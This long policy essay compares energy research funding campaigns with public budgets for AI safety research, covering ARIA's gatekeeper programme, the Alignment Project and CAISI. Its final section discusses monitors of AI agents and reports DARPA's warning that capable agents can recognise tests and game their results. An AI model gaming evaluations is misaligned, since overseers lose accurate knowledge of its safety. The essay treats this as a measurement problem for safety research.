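In a 2022 *Nature Energy* paper, Jonas Meckling of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues studied what drove public energy research budgets in major economies from 2000 to 2018. One dataset covered government spending on energy research, development and demonstration in China, India and the member countries of the International Energy Agency. The other covered 57 public institutions, including ARPA-E, in eight major economies. The researchers also read government reports to see how officials justified new spending, according to the University of Cambridge.

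Total energy research spending in seven of the eight economies (all but India) grew by 84 per cent, from $10.9 billion in 2001 to $20.1 billion in 2018, according to the Belfer Center. Clean technologies such as solar, wind and storage rose from 46 to 63 per cent of the total, which implies that spending on them grew to about two and a half times its 2001 level. In Cipher's *Global ‘coopetition’ accelerates public investment in energy innovation* (2022), Meckling gave 84 per cent as the growth in clean energy research alone, but in both universities' accounts the figure covers all energy research.

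The researchers reached these conclusions about the possible causes:

- **Oil prices.** Clean energy research budgets kept growing after 2008 even though oil became cheaper.
- **Recessions.** The 2008 crisis produced no statistically significant increase in research on new clean energy. Governments mostly gave more to fossil and nuclear research.
- **China.** Chinese spending on clean energy research grew by at least 10 per cent in every year but one between 2003 and 2014. Officials elsewhere increasingly cited Chinese competition to justify their own budgets.
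- **Mission Innovation.** The 2015 pledge to double clean energy research led to significant increases in the eight economies for at least three years, though they missed the target.

These findings cover several countries together, so they can't show what happened in a single case. ARPA-E, for example, got its first budget because of a recession, even though stimulus spending did little for clean energy research overall. A government report also shows the argument officials thought would persuade people, which may not be why they approved the money.

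Neither dataset recorded what advocates did, but their influence may account for part of the Mission Innovation result. ITIF had called for governments to double their spending before they made the pledge. ITIF's *Mission Innovation Phase 2* (2023) reported that, of the members it tracked, only the United Kingdom had doubled its spending by the end of 2020. ITIF's *Most Nations Woefully Underinvest in Clean Energy Innovation Despite Pledges* (2023) reported that members' combined spending rose by only 14 per cent as a share of national output between 2015 and 2020. These findings are compatible with the Mission Innovation result, because a pledge can raise spending and still fall far short of its target.

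### What lobbying bought for other research

Studies of medical and university research have measured advocacy more directly. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), by the sociologist Rachel Best, tracked federal funding and patient groups for 53 diseases over 19 years. For every $1,000 that groups spent on lobbying, their disease received on average $25,000 more research money the next year, according to The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013).

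But this is a correlation, and a disease in the news may attract both lobbyists and research money. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, a study of rare diseases, also found that lobbying was correlated with political support in Congress, so it doesn't settle whether lobbying was the cause.

Best's study covered years when the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, was growing fast, as she pointed out in a statement quoted by Healio (2012). Best (2019) found in *Budget Battles* that disease campaigns were most successful in such years and rarely took money from one another. When medical research did compete with other federal spending, it tended to win against more politically controversial programmes. Clean energy is more controversial than curing disease, so its advocates are more likely to lose such contests.

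John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman studied universities that lobbied for earmarks, sums that legislators write into a spending bill for a named institution. Earmarks suit this kind of study because the law states who gets how much, and a 1995 disclosure law made universities report what they spent on lobbying. The researchers adjusted for differences between universities, such as academic ranking and whether they had a medical school. Their main estimates appear in de Figueiredo and Silverman (2002), *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*:

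| Who represented the university | Average earmark money per dollar of lobbying |
|---|---|
| A member of the House Appropriations Committee | $20 to $36 |
| A member of the Senate Appropriations Committee | $11 to $17 |
| Neither | about zero |

The version they published in 2006 was more cautious and allowed that universities without a committee member might get some benefit.

Earmarks are a poor guide to campaigns for a national research budget. A legislator who wins an earmark can announce a new laboratory back home, while money added to ARPA-E's budget goes to whoever wins the agency's competitions. The estimates are also averages, and a donor deciding whether to add to a campaign needs to know what the next dollar will do. Suppose a university spends $100,000 on lobbying and gets $2 million, or $20 per dollar. Another $10,000 might bring in only $10,000 more, because the university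 has already made its best requests. De Figueiredo and Silverman could not rule out that universities with a committee member were already getting back only a dollar for each extra dollar they spent.

One finding about university lobbying does fit ARPA-E's history. Lobbying paid off when the university's own legislator sat on the committee that controlled the money, and Senator Lamar Alexander sat on such a committee during most of the attempts to close the agency.

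### A campaign that costs $10 million

Suppose, using invented figures, that donors spend $10 million on a campaign, Congress then adds $500 million to research budgets, and the campaign deserves 5 per cent of the credit. The campaign's share is then $25 million, or $2.50 of added research money for each dollar donated.

If Congress took half of the $500 million from other research programmes, research as a whole gained only $250 million, and each dollar yields $1.25. The next table shows the results for different shares of the credit.

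| Campaign's share of the credit | Research money per dollar donated | If half the money displaced other research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| 1 per cent | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 5 per cent | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| 20 per cent | $10.00 | $5.00 |

The campaign's cost and the $500 million are easy to look up, but the campaign's share of the credit is a judgment, and here it changes the result by a factor of 40. The campaign brought in more than it cost if it deserves over 2 per cent of the credit, or over 4 per cent if half the money was displaced.

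Even a high ratio doesn't show that the campaign was good for the country. Taxpayers provide the $500 million, so the campaign's value to the country depends on what the research achieves and what else the money could have paid for.

### The models donors used

Let's Fund, a group that researches policy problems and raises money online for nonprofits working on them, used a similar calculation before funding ITIF. Its spreadsheet, *Cost-effectiveness of Clean Energy R&D policy research*, has three scenarios.

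| Input | Pessimistic | Realistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly research budget that might grow | $7.1bn | $11.1bn | $15bn |
| Increase if the work succeeds | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that it succeeds | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Cost over three years | $2m | $1.5m | $0.5m |
| **Research money per dollar** | **$0.40** | **$37** | **$1,500** |

In the realistic case, 10 per cent of $11.1 billion is about $1.1 billion, and a 5 per cent chance of that is worth about $55 million. Dividing by the $1.5 million cost gives $37 for each dollar spent.

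The best result is about 4,200 times the worst. The size of the increase accounts for a factor of 50, the chance of success (which Let's Fund marked as subjective) for 10, the cost for four and the size of the budget for two. For the 50 per cent increase, Let's Fund assumed that ITIF's work could close the whole gap between what Mission Innovation's members were on course to spend and what they had promised. The model also compares three years of costs with only one year of extra research money, which makes its estimates more conservative.

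From 2019, Let's Fund raised about $1 million from some 2,000 donors for ITIF's Center for Clean Energy Innovation. In a 2024 review, Let's Fund estimated that the centre might have shifted more than $100 million from installing clean energy to researching it, which is different from increasing the total budget. Its middle estimate was that US stimulus spending had provided $42 billion for energy research and demonstration. It put the centre's influence on that sum at 0.1 to 10 per cent and gave the donors a tenth of the centre's credit.

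A reader pointed out that the centre's average influence was about 5 per cent in this model but 0.4 per cent in another version of the analysis. With $42 billion and the donors' tenth, each dollar donated would have shifted $210 at 5 per cent and $17 at 0.4 per cent. The reader preferred the lower figure because Let's Fund had described the centre as one of hundreds of important players. The review's author agreed that the influence estimate was the weakest part of the analysis but thought both figures were roughly valid.

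Let's Fund also gave a timeline. The centre's staff had helped write *Energizing America*, the 2020 budget plan by Varun Sivaram, David Sandalow and colleagues, which John Kerry endorsed. Sivaram went to work for Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, in January 2021, another co-author joined DOE that May, and the infrastructure law passed in November. This shows that people in government knew the centre's work, but Kerry's job was diplomacy, and nothing in the timeline shows that any sum in the law would have been different without the centre.

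Another commenter distrusted the numbers but still thought the grant was an excellent bet, because slightly improving a single decision would justify it. The arithmetic is right, since $1 million is only 0.0024 per cent of $42 billion, but the same argument would justify funding almost any group that tries to influence a large budget, including one that achieves nothing.

Founders Pledge made a more detailed estimate in 2021, though for a tax credit rather than a research budget. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, had campaigned for a larger credit for capturing carbon dioxide, which Congress passed in 2018. Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* assumed a 95 per cent chance that other groups would have pushed for the credit anyway, and that it would have come two years later if they hadn't. It also assumed a 50 per cent chance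 that the credit had no effect. The campaign cost about $4 million, which gave an estimate of $1.63 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in the United States. Including the effect of cheaper carbon capture around the world lowered the estimate to $0.11 per tonne.

Founders Pledge called these assumptions extremely conservative. They explicitly allow for failure, which makes them easy to test. If the chance that the group was essential were 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the domestic cost would be $16.30 per tonne. The group supplied the figures for the campaign's cost and effects. The campaign was also one of the group's best results, so Founders Pledge assumed that the group's average project was a tenth as cost-effective.

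By 2025 the charity wanted to compare many possible campaigns. Founders Pledge's *Methodological Appendix* (2025) multiplies four factors: the emissions at stake, how close the decision is, how much donors can influence it, and how far new money would add to what others already give. A decision counts as closest when the odds are even. Experts' judgments supplied the odds:

| Possible decision | Chance of it happening anyway | Donors' influence, from 0 to 1 |
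|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent cut to DOE's innovation budget | 60 to 80% | 0.21 to 0.71 |
| 40 per cent cut | 20 to 40% | 0.21 to 0.71 |

The model treats a 70 per cent chance and a 30 per cent chance as equally close, so these two decisions score the same on both measures. Preventing the larger cut ranks higher only because more is at stake. The influence score is relative, and a 1 doesn't mean donors are certain to succeed. A donor can therefore use the model to choose between campaigns, but not to predict how much research money a dollar will protect.

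Readers can check later claims against the published odds. In February 2025 Founders Pledge put the chance that DOE's loan office would go dormant at 20 to 50 per cent. It then gave $1 million to coordinate eight conservative-leaning groups that defended the office. When Congress kept the office open, the charity reported that the groups had succeeded. They may have helped, but the charity had itself forecast a 50 to 80 per cent chance that the office would survive anyway.

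Several groups can also claim the same success. Founders Pledge's *How Philanthropists Can Impact $60B+ of Innovation Funding* says donor-funded research "directly led" to DOE's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which the 2021 infrastructure law created with $21 billion over five years. It credits a 2019 report that the EFI Foundation co-wrote, and mentions earlier proposals by the AEIC. Let's Fund noted that ITIF's centre had also advocated funding for the office. If the office needed the work of all three groups, each could truthfully say it wouldn't exist without them, but donors who added up those claims would count the $21 billion three times. DOE has since eliminated the office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New DOE Re-Organization Raises Uncertainty for American Science, Energy Innovation, and Affordability*.

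### ARPA-E's creation and the AEIC's demands

The case for outside influence is much stronger for ARPA-E's creation than for the AEIC's demands. The National Academies proposed ARPA-E before anyone introduced a bill to create it, and the rival causes don't explain some features of the law. High oil prices could have led Congress to spend more on energy research, but they don't explain why it modelled an agency on DARPA or authorised $300 million for the first year, exactly what the Academies had proposed.

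The Academies' report almost certainly shaped ARPA-E, but Congress might have created something similar without it. The stimulus money that first funded the agency probably displaced little other research. But members of Congress had asked for the report and the Academies had paid for it, so a donor can't use ARPA-E's first $415 million to calculate the return on a campaign.

The AEIC made specific requests for each programme. If the council's requests had driven budgets, the programmes for which it wanted the largest increases should have grown most, but the 2026 budgets don't fit that pattern. After inflation, efficiency and renewables had grown little or shrunk since 2010, and fossil energy had shrunk. Fusion, for which the council had wanted almost no increase, had grown by about 30 per cent. Only nuclear fission, which roughly doubled, grew about as much as the council had asked.

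The council looks more successful judged by the 2022 budget. According to Let's Fund, DOE's budget for energy research and demonstration reached $17 billion that year, including $9 billion from the infrastructure law. The total is about $12 billion in 2005 dollars, or three-quarters of what the council had wanted. But this was 12 years after the request, and many other groups had asked for the same things by then. Figures in ITIF's *Further Energizing Innovation* (2022) imply that the regular budget was still under $10 billion.

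Missing a target doesn't prove a campaign had no effect, because budgets might have fallen further without it. The best place to look for the AEIC's influence is probably ARPA-E's survival during Trump's first term, when the council's business leaders defended the agency and Republican appropriators kept funding it. Showing that the business leaders influenced the appropriators would take evidence from inside Congress.

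### Following a decision through Congress

Researchers could look for that evidence by tracing one decision through documents and interviews. Suppose a subcommittee's draft bill of 1 June gives ARPA-E $300 million. On 5 June two executives meet the chairman and leave a memo that recommends $350 million for a new battery programme. The draft of 10 June has $350 million and includes two sentences from the memo. The meeting very probably changed the draft. If the draft of 1 June already had $350 million, the meeting can't have caused the increase, even if the executives say it did.

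Even a clear change in a draft bill may not affect the final law. House and Senate negotiators might have settled on $350 million without that change, so a researcher would also need the other chamber's bill and the negotiators' recollections. Interviews with staff who opposed the increase would be especially useful, because those staff have no reason to flatter the advocates.

It is harder to judge the advocacy by votes. The House Science Committee rejected ARPA-E in 2006 by voice vote, which doesn't record each member's position. ARPA-E's annual funding is a small item in a very large spending bill, so a vote for the bill is weak evidence of support for the agency. A recorded committee vote on an amendment about ARPA-E alone would be much stronger evidence, particularly if a member had changed sides after a briefing.

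Some of the earlier steps can already be traced. The EFI Foundation reports that congressional offices have used its database of DOE spending and staffing, which Founders Pledge helped fund. Researchers could ask which offices used it, and whether any then changed a budget figure or a question at a hearing.

Donors could make such work easier by writing down their forecasts before each campaign, as Founders Pledge did in 2025. One forecast proves little, because an event with a 30 per cent chance often happens. But if a donor backed 40 campaigns, and independent forecasters had given each a 30 per cent chance of succeeding without the donor's money, about 12 should succeed anyway. If 20 succeeded, that would be fairly good evidence that the money had made a difference.

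## Public money for AI safety research and the campaigns to raise it

Several governments now pay for AI safety research, but far less than its advocates have asked for. The best-known demands would require billions. Britain has the largest of the budgets described here. Its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful AI models and studies their risks, had £66 million for 2025/26, and its research agency ARIA is putting £59 million into one programme that copies the ARPA model.

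### What governments spend

Britain, the United States and Canada each have a public institute for AI safety. These institutes employ staff to test models, and some also give grants to outside researchers, so their total budgets are a poor guide to how much research they pay for.

| Funder | Sum | Period | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly research grants** | | | |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Mathematical proof that AI systems and software behave safely |
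| AI Security Institute and partners, Alignment Project | £27m, partly private | First round, 2025 to 2026 | Research on making AI do what people intend |
| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £5m | Launched in 2025 | Grants of up to £200,000 on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems |
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m, partly private | From 2023 | University research on AI systems with strong safety assurances |
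| **Mainly testing, staff and standards** | | | |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m, then £60m a year | 2025/26, then to 2029/30 | Testing, staff and research |
| The same, additional | £120m | Announced October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2024 | Testing and standards |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | Research and testing |
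| European Commission's AI Office | About €9m | Offered in 2025 | Contractors who help it assess the riskiest models |

Governments announced the American, Canadian and EU sums between 2023 and 2025, and later budgets may differ. Adding up the rows would count some money twice, because the British and Canadian institutes both contribute to the Alignment Project. The EU also funds research on trustworthy AI through Horizon Europe, its main research programme, but that funding also serves aims other than safety.

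Before October 2026, the British institute was due for a small cut. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations". The four-year total of £240 million was 0.4 per cent of the ministry's research budget. Under the same research spending plan, ARIA's yearly budget would rise from £184 million to £400 million.

The government then announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If all of this is in addition to the earlier plan and falls within the same four years, the institute's budget will grow by half. The announcement doesn't give separate figures for grants, testing and staff.

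The whole package, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026*, was more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. It includes the institute's £120 million and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Together, these two items make up less than a quarter of the total. Another £165 million is for biosecurity, mostly for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and the rest includes money for cyber defence and investment in AI companies. These other items may be good uses of public money, but most of them are for protection against biological threats and cyberattacks, so a campaigner who quoted the £700 million as spending on AI safety research would overstate that spending several times over.

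### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, opened in 2023 as Britain's version of DARPA. Like ARPA-E, it lets a programme director choose a neglected problem and decide how to spend money on it. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed ARIA's AI safety programme.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, began with a weakness in how developers test their models. They put a set of questions to a model, or ask skilled people to try to make it misbehave. A bad answer proves that there is a problem, but a clean result proves little, because users will try things the testers never thought of. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee for every situation a system might meet. In symbols, if I is the set of possible starting conditions and p is the highest acceptable risk, then

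P(unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p for every C in I.

This is stricter than passing a test on average. Suppose an AI system that controls a power grid faces 1,000 equally likely conditions, and the acceptable risk of a blackout is 1 in 10,000. The system is safe in 999 of the conditions, but in the other, a rare kind of storm, it causes a blackout 5 per cent of the time. Its average risk is 1 in 20,000, which is acceptable on an average test, but it fails Dalrymple's test because its risk in the storm is above the limit.

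He proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only once it had such a guarantee. For the grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, build a mathematical model of the power stations, lines, demand and weather. People check the model.
2. They write down what counts as safe. Dalrymple's own example limits the chance that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, so a blackout that would have happened anyway doesn't count against it.
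3. They train the AI controller, and a separate AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the limit.
4. A small program, simple enough for people to verify, checks the proof. If the proof fails, the engineers retrain the controller and try again.

People don't have to trust the AI that finds the proof, because the checking program would reject a false one, but they do have to trust the model of the grid. If the engineers forget that power lines sag in a heatwave, the power can still fail even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple's answer was to start with fields that scientists already understand well, where the difficulty is the number of components.

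He also had a political aim. If the method worked, governments and AI companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He estimated that they would have reason to agree if the work took less than 15 years and such systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

### What ARIA funded

The £59 million was about two and a half times the budget of a typical ARPA-E programme. Dalrymple divided the work into three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to build the gatekeeper, and applications in industries such as energy.

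Funding went first to the theory behind the tools. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* advertised up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected 10 to 16 awards. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, two of them led by independent researchers. The projects include work at Oxford on certifying AI agents and at Tallinn on mathematical languages made of diagrams. Dalrymple expected the theorists to change direction every few months if the work required it, as ARPA-E's program directors redirect their teams.

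He had planned to fund applications last but moved them forward after outside experts said he needed to know early what users wanted. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built models of how medicines reach patients.

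The largest award was to be £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a non-profit organisation that would do the machine learning. Dalrymple wanted the organisation to work under tight security because the same methods could help people misuse AI. ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

### How the programme changed

ARIA never made the £18 million award. In the agency's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon exist anyway. He told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed shortly before applications closed. ARIA moved the money to the tools.

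In 2026 ARIA made a second cancellation, dropping the next round of work on applications in energy, supply chains and similar fields. It let existing projects finish and turned to cybersecurity. It said fast progress had disproved an assumption behind the applications work, that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run the programme from the start, took over as director.

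In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 revision of the plan, Ammann also set aside Dalrymple's political aim for the time being. She judged that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society harder to attack. AI now writes software much faster than people can check it, so her programme would have AI produce proofs along with the code. DARPA had already shown on a small scale that security proofs could work, when software with such mathematical proofs withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. These proofs used to take too much human labour for large systems, and Ammann hopes AI can reduce that labour.

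By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals from "blue teams" at any time and reviewing them every quarter. The selected teams build an important piece of software, such as one that protects a network, and prove its main security properties. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team" attacks the result.

The cancelled award supports the case for the ARPA model, because a director with a fixed plan might have spent £18 million on abilities that AI companies were about to provide for free. ARPA-E itself rarely ended projects early in its first years. ARIA had an easier decision because it cancelled the award before choosing a winner and so didn't have to take money from a team already at work, though the preparatory teams still lost months on the competition.

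The changes also make the £59 million harder to classify as AI safety funding. Dalrymple originally asked how to keep a powerful AI system within agreed limits, which is AI safety research by any definition. Verified firewalls protect people against attackers, some of whom will use AI, but they would be useful even without AI. Ammann's tools could still serve the original purpose, since she wants them to cover neural networks and physical control systems as well as ordinary code. The programme ends in late 2027, and there is little evidence on whether its tools work until the software has faced real attackers.

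### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute took a more conventional approach to research grants and shared the cost with other governments, foundations and companies. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI do what people intend and remain under their control. Its partners initially contributed over £15 million. By February 2026 they had added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

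The other partners include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, ARIA, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Amazon's cloud business offered £5 million in computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The taxpayer's share of the £27 million is unknown because no breakdown by partner has been published.

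More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round. The institute shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or about one applicant in 13. The average grant was £450,000. Expert reviewers and a board chose the winners, so the fund works more like a research council than like ARPA-E, although the institute's own researchers also advise the winners.

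One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems behaving as intended. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Many of the grants bring people from outside AI into the field, which matters if a shortage of researchers limits progress as much as a shortage of money does.

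The AI Security Institute said in February that the next round would open in the summer. Its web page *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A one-off round is a weak basis for a research career, because a mathematician who moved into alignment on a first grant has no assurance of a second. The government could fund more rounds from the £120 million, but it hasn't said that it will.

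Company money also creates a conflict of interest. The institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic and relies on access to them, while both companies contribute to its £27 million research fund. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the total. It says it wants to support independent work outside the leading AI companies, and a separate charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer OpenAI's grant. The conflict is less serious because the money is for outside researchers, not the institute's testers. It would be more serious if the fund came to depend on companies that could withdraw after an unwelcome test result.

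### The demands

The largest demand was for AI research in general. In its final report in 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Its main argument was competition with China. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer endorsed the figure in 2024, but spending stayed at a few billion dollars a year. The commission didn't propose reserving any of the money for safety research.

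In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in Science in 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on governments and large technology companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. A third of the commission's $32 billion a year would have been nearly $11 billion, about 1,000 times what Congress allowed the American institute in 2024.

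Unlike a fixed sum, a fraction grows with spending on AI, but it is also easy to meet on paper. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales, and a company could count all of it as safety research. The one-third figure reflects how important the signatories thought safety was. Like the AEIC's $16 billion for energy, it is not an estimate of what the research would cost or achieve. No major government has adopted the target.

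Campaigners for the American institute asked for much less and came closer to getting it. In 2023 Anthropic urged Congress to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, another $15 million a year for work on AI. The White House soon created the US AI Safety Institute within the agency, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. The White House had also wanted money for the institute, so Anthropic can't claim the $10 million as its own achievement.

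In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter asking Congress to authorise the institute in law before the end of the year. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a technology trade association organised the letter. Congress didn't pass the legislation, so the institute had no law protecting it when the Trump administration took office. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to standards and national security.

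Britain pledged £120 million after a series of security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that these incidents had put governments under pressure to act. They may explain the timing of the pledge, but advocates could have prepared the request long before, and the public record so far doesn't show who persuaded the Treasury.

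### Foundations and companies

A single foundation can match a government's grant programme in this field. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) came from more than a dozen partners. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the National Science Foundation's $20 million programme, so some of the US government's AI safety grants depended on private money.

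The British institute's budget was roughly $80 million a year before the increase, already larger than that of either grant programme. It spends much of that on more than 100 technical staff and on testing models, which a foundation can't easily do without a government's standing.

AI companies probably spend more on safety than governments do, but they don't publish comparable accounts. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never received the promised computing power. Outsiders had no budget to check the promise against, but they can look up how much Congress or DSIT has given an institute.

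In-kind support from companies is also hard to value. OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is spending on it. If £1 million of model use costs a company £400,000 to supply, a £1 million credit costs it only £400,000, and less still if the laboratory would never have been a paying customer. The laboratory can't pay its scientists with credits, and the credits tie its work to the two companies' products.

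## Applying the energy method to AI safety budgets

Campaigners for AI safety money could copy much of what worked for ARPA-E: a specific plan from a respected body, sponsors in both parties, and a law already in place when money became available. But they probably need to move faster. ARPA-E made its first grants four years after the National Academies proposed it, and some forecasters expect that in much less than four years, AI will be able to do the best AI researchers' jobs.

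### How much to ask for

Neither the demand for $16 billion in energy research funding nor the call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety included an estimate of what the research would cost. The National Commission on Energy Policy's smaller request is a better model because it gave Congress something to check.

Some members of Congress are now looking for a better budget figure for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had at most $10 million for 2026. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He then withdrew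 the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet say how much the center needed.

A campaign could produce that estimate by pricing each of the center's duties separately, based on how many models it must test and how many people and how much computing power each test takes. The estimate would also show members which duties the center would have to drop if it had only $20 million. It should cover only a year or two, because costs and needs in AI change quickly. For example, in spring 2025 ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) offered £18 million to a single winner, but the agency abandoned the award within about six months.

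### Who should ask

Like the energy council's executives, the heads of AI companies could say from experience that companies won't pay for enough research. But they would be asking taxpayers to help fund research on the risks of their own products.

Independent scientists would make better lead witnesses, ideally at Congress's request, as in 2005. The National Academies' committee took only ten weeks, so this step needn't be slow. Researchers can also advise on a new agency before it is set up. While politicians were still designing a UK version of ARPA, Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton, who worked on extreme risks at Oxford and Cambridge, advised the British Parliament on its focus and funding. The resulting agency, ARIA, later chose AI safety for one of its programmes, though their advice may not have been the reason.

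Defence officials are another possibility, because they want to use AI in places where a failure could kill people. Chief AI officers from more than 15 US defence and intelligence agencies attended a January 2026 workshop to plan AI Forge, a programme that DARPA runs with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). An officer who can't certify an AI system for use has a reason to want safety research, and has no commercial interest in it.

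### Which institution should run it

AI Forge is the closest American counterpart to ARPA-E in AI safety. It funds university research on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model doing what its operators intend) and robustness against deliberate attack.

ARPA-E's supporters worried mainly about its independence from the rest of DOE, but the problem for CAISI is its possible role as a regulator. According to LawAI, the draft Great American AI Act, from Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would give CAISI $100 million a year, move it out of the federal measurement agency and make it partly a regulator. Researchers might hesitate to criticise a regulator that also paid their grants, so NSF or DARPA could choose the projects while CAISI tested the results.

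The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* goes much further. It proposes compelling the leaders of the top AI companies to cooperate on a joint project under officials at DOE or another civilian agency. That could give government researchers the access to models they lack, but Congress would find the plan far harder to pass than a grant programme.

### When Congress might act

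If the CAISI bill becomes law, it could prepare the center to receive money from an unexpected spending bill, as the 2007 law did for ARPA-E. Interest in AI is high in both parties. By September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Money is harder to find. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the government pledged $5 billion for using AI in science, while the White House's senior science adviser said in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Safety advocates could ask for a share of the $5 billion. Two per cent would be $100 million, enough to fund Obernolte's withdrawn amendment for one year. But they would then compete with other scientists for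 the same money, which ARPA-E's supporters tried to avoid by promising to take only new funds.

### How to measure success

Before it spends anything, a safety campaign could ask independent forecasters to predict CAISI's 2028 appropriation, and later compare the result with their forecast.

An AI safety programme would also need a different measure of success. ARPA-E counts the private investment its projects attract, but AI investors fund products they expect to sell, which may have little to do with safety. A better measure would be how many AI systems in use rely on methods the programme funded, and whether independent testers find that those systems cause less harm.

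### Does the ARPA model fit?

The ARPA model suits young technologies that the market neglects and whose progress people can measure. AI safety research is young, and DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the program's guide for applicants, describes the program's problems as underfunded because they have no immediate commercial payoff. But AI companies can take up a neglected problem quickly, as ARIA discovered, so a program director would have to keep checking that the problem is still neglected. DARPA plans to revise its guide every six months for a similar reason.

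Measurement is the weakest point, because the guide sets out 15 research challenges without a numerical target for any of them. Some could have a target. Suppose a program director wants software that monitors AI agents and stops harmful actions, and 100 in every million actions are harmful. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms to catch 95 real problems, and people would soon switch it off. If the director set a target of one false alarm per 10,000 harmless actions, a monitor that still caught 95 per cent of harmful actions would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all its alarms would be real.

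This target is as definite as ARPA-E's cost target for car batteries, but harder to test reliably. DARPA warns that capable AI agents can learn to recognise a test and game the result, which a battery can't do. A target for interpretability would be even harder to set, since an explanation can be clear and convincing but wrong. The ARPA model therefore suits work on monitoring and defence against attacks better than work on theories of how AI systems form goals, which may need the more flexible grants that research councils give.

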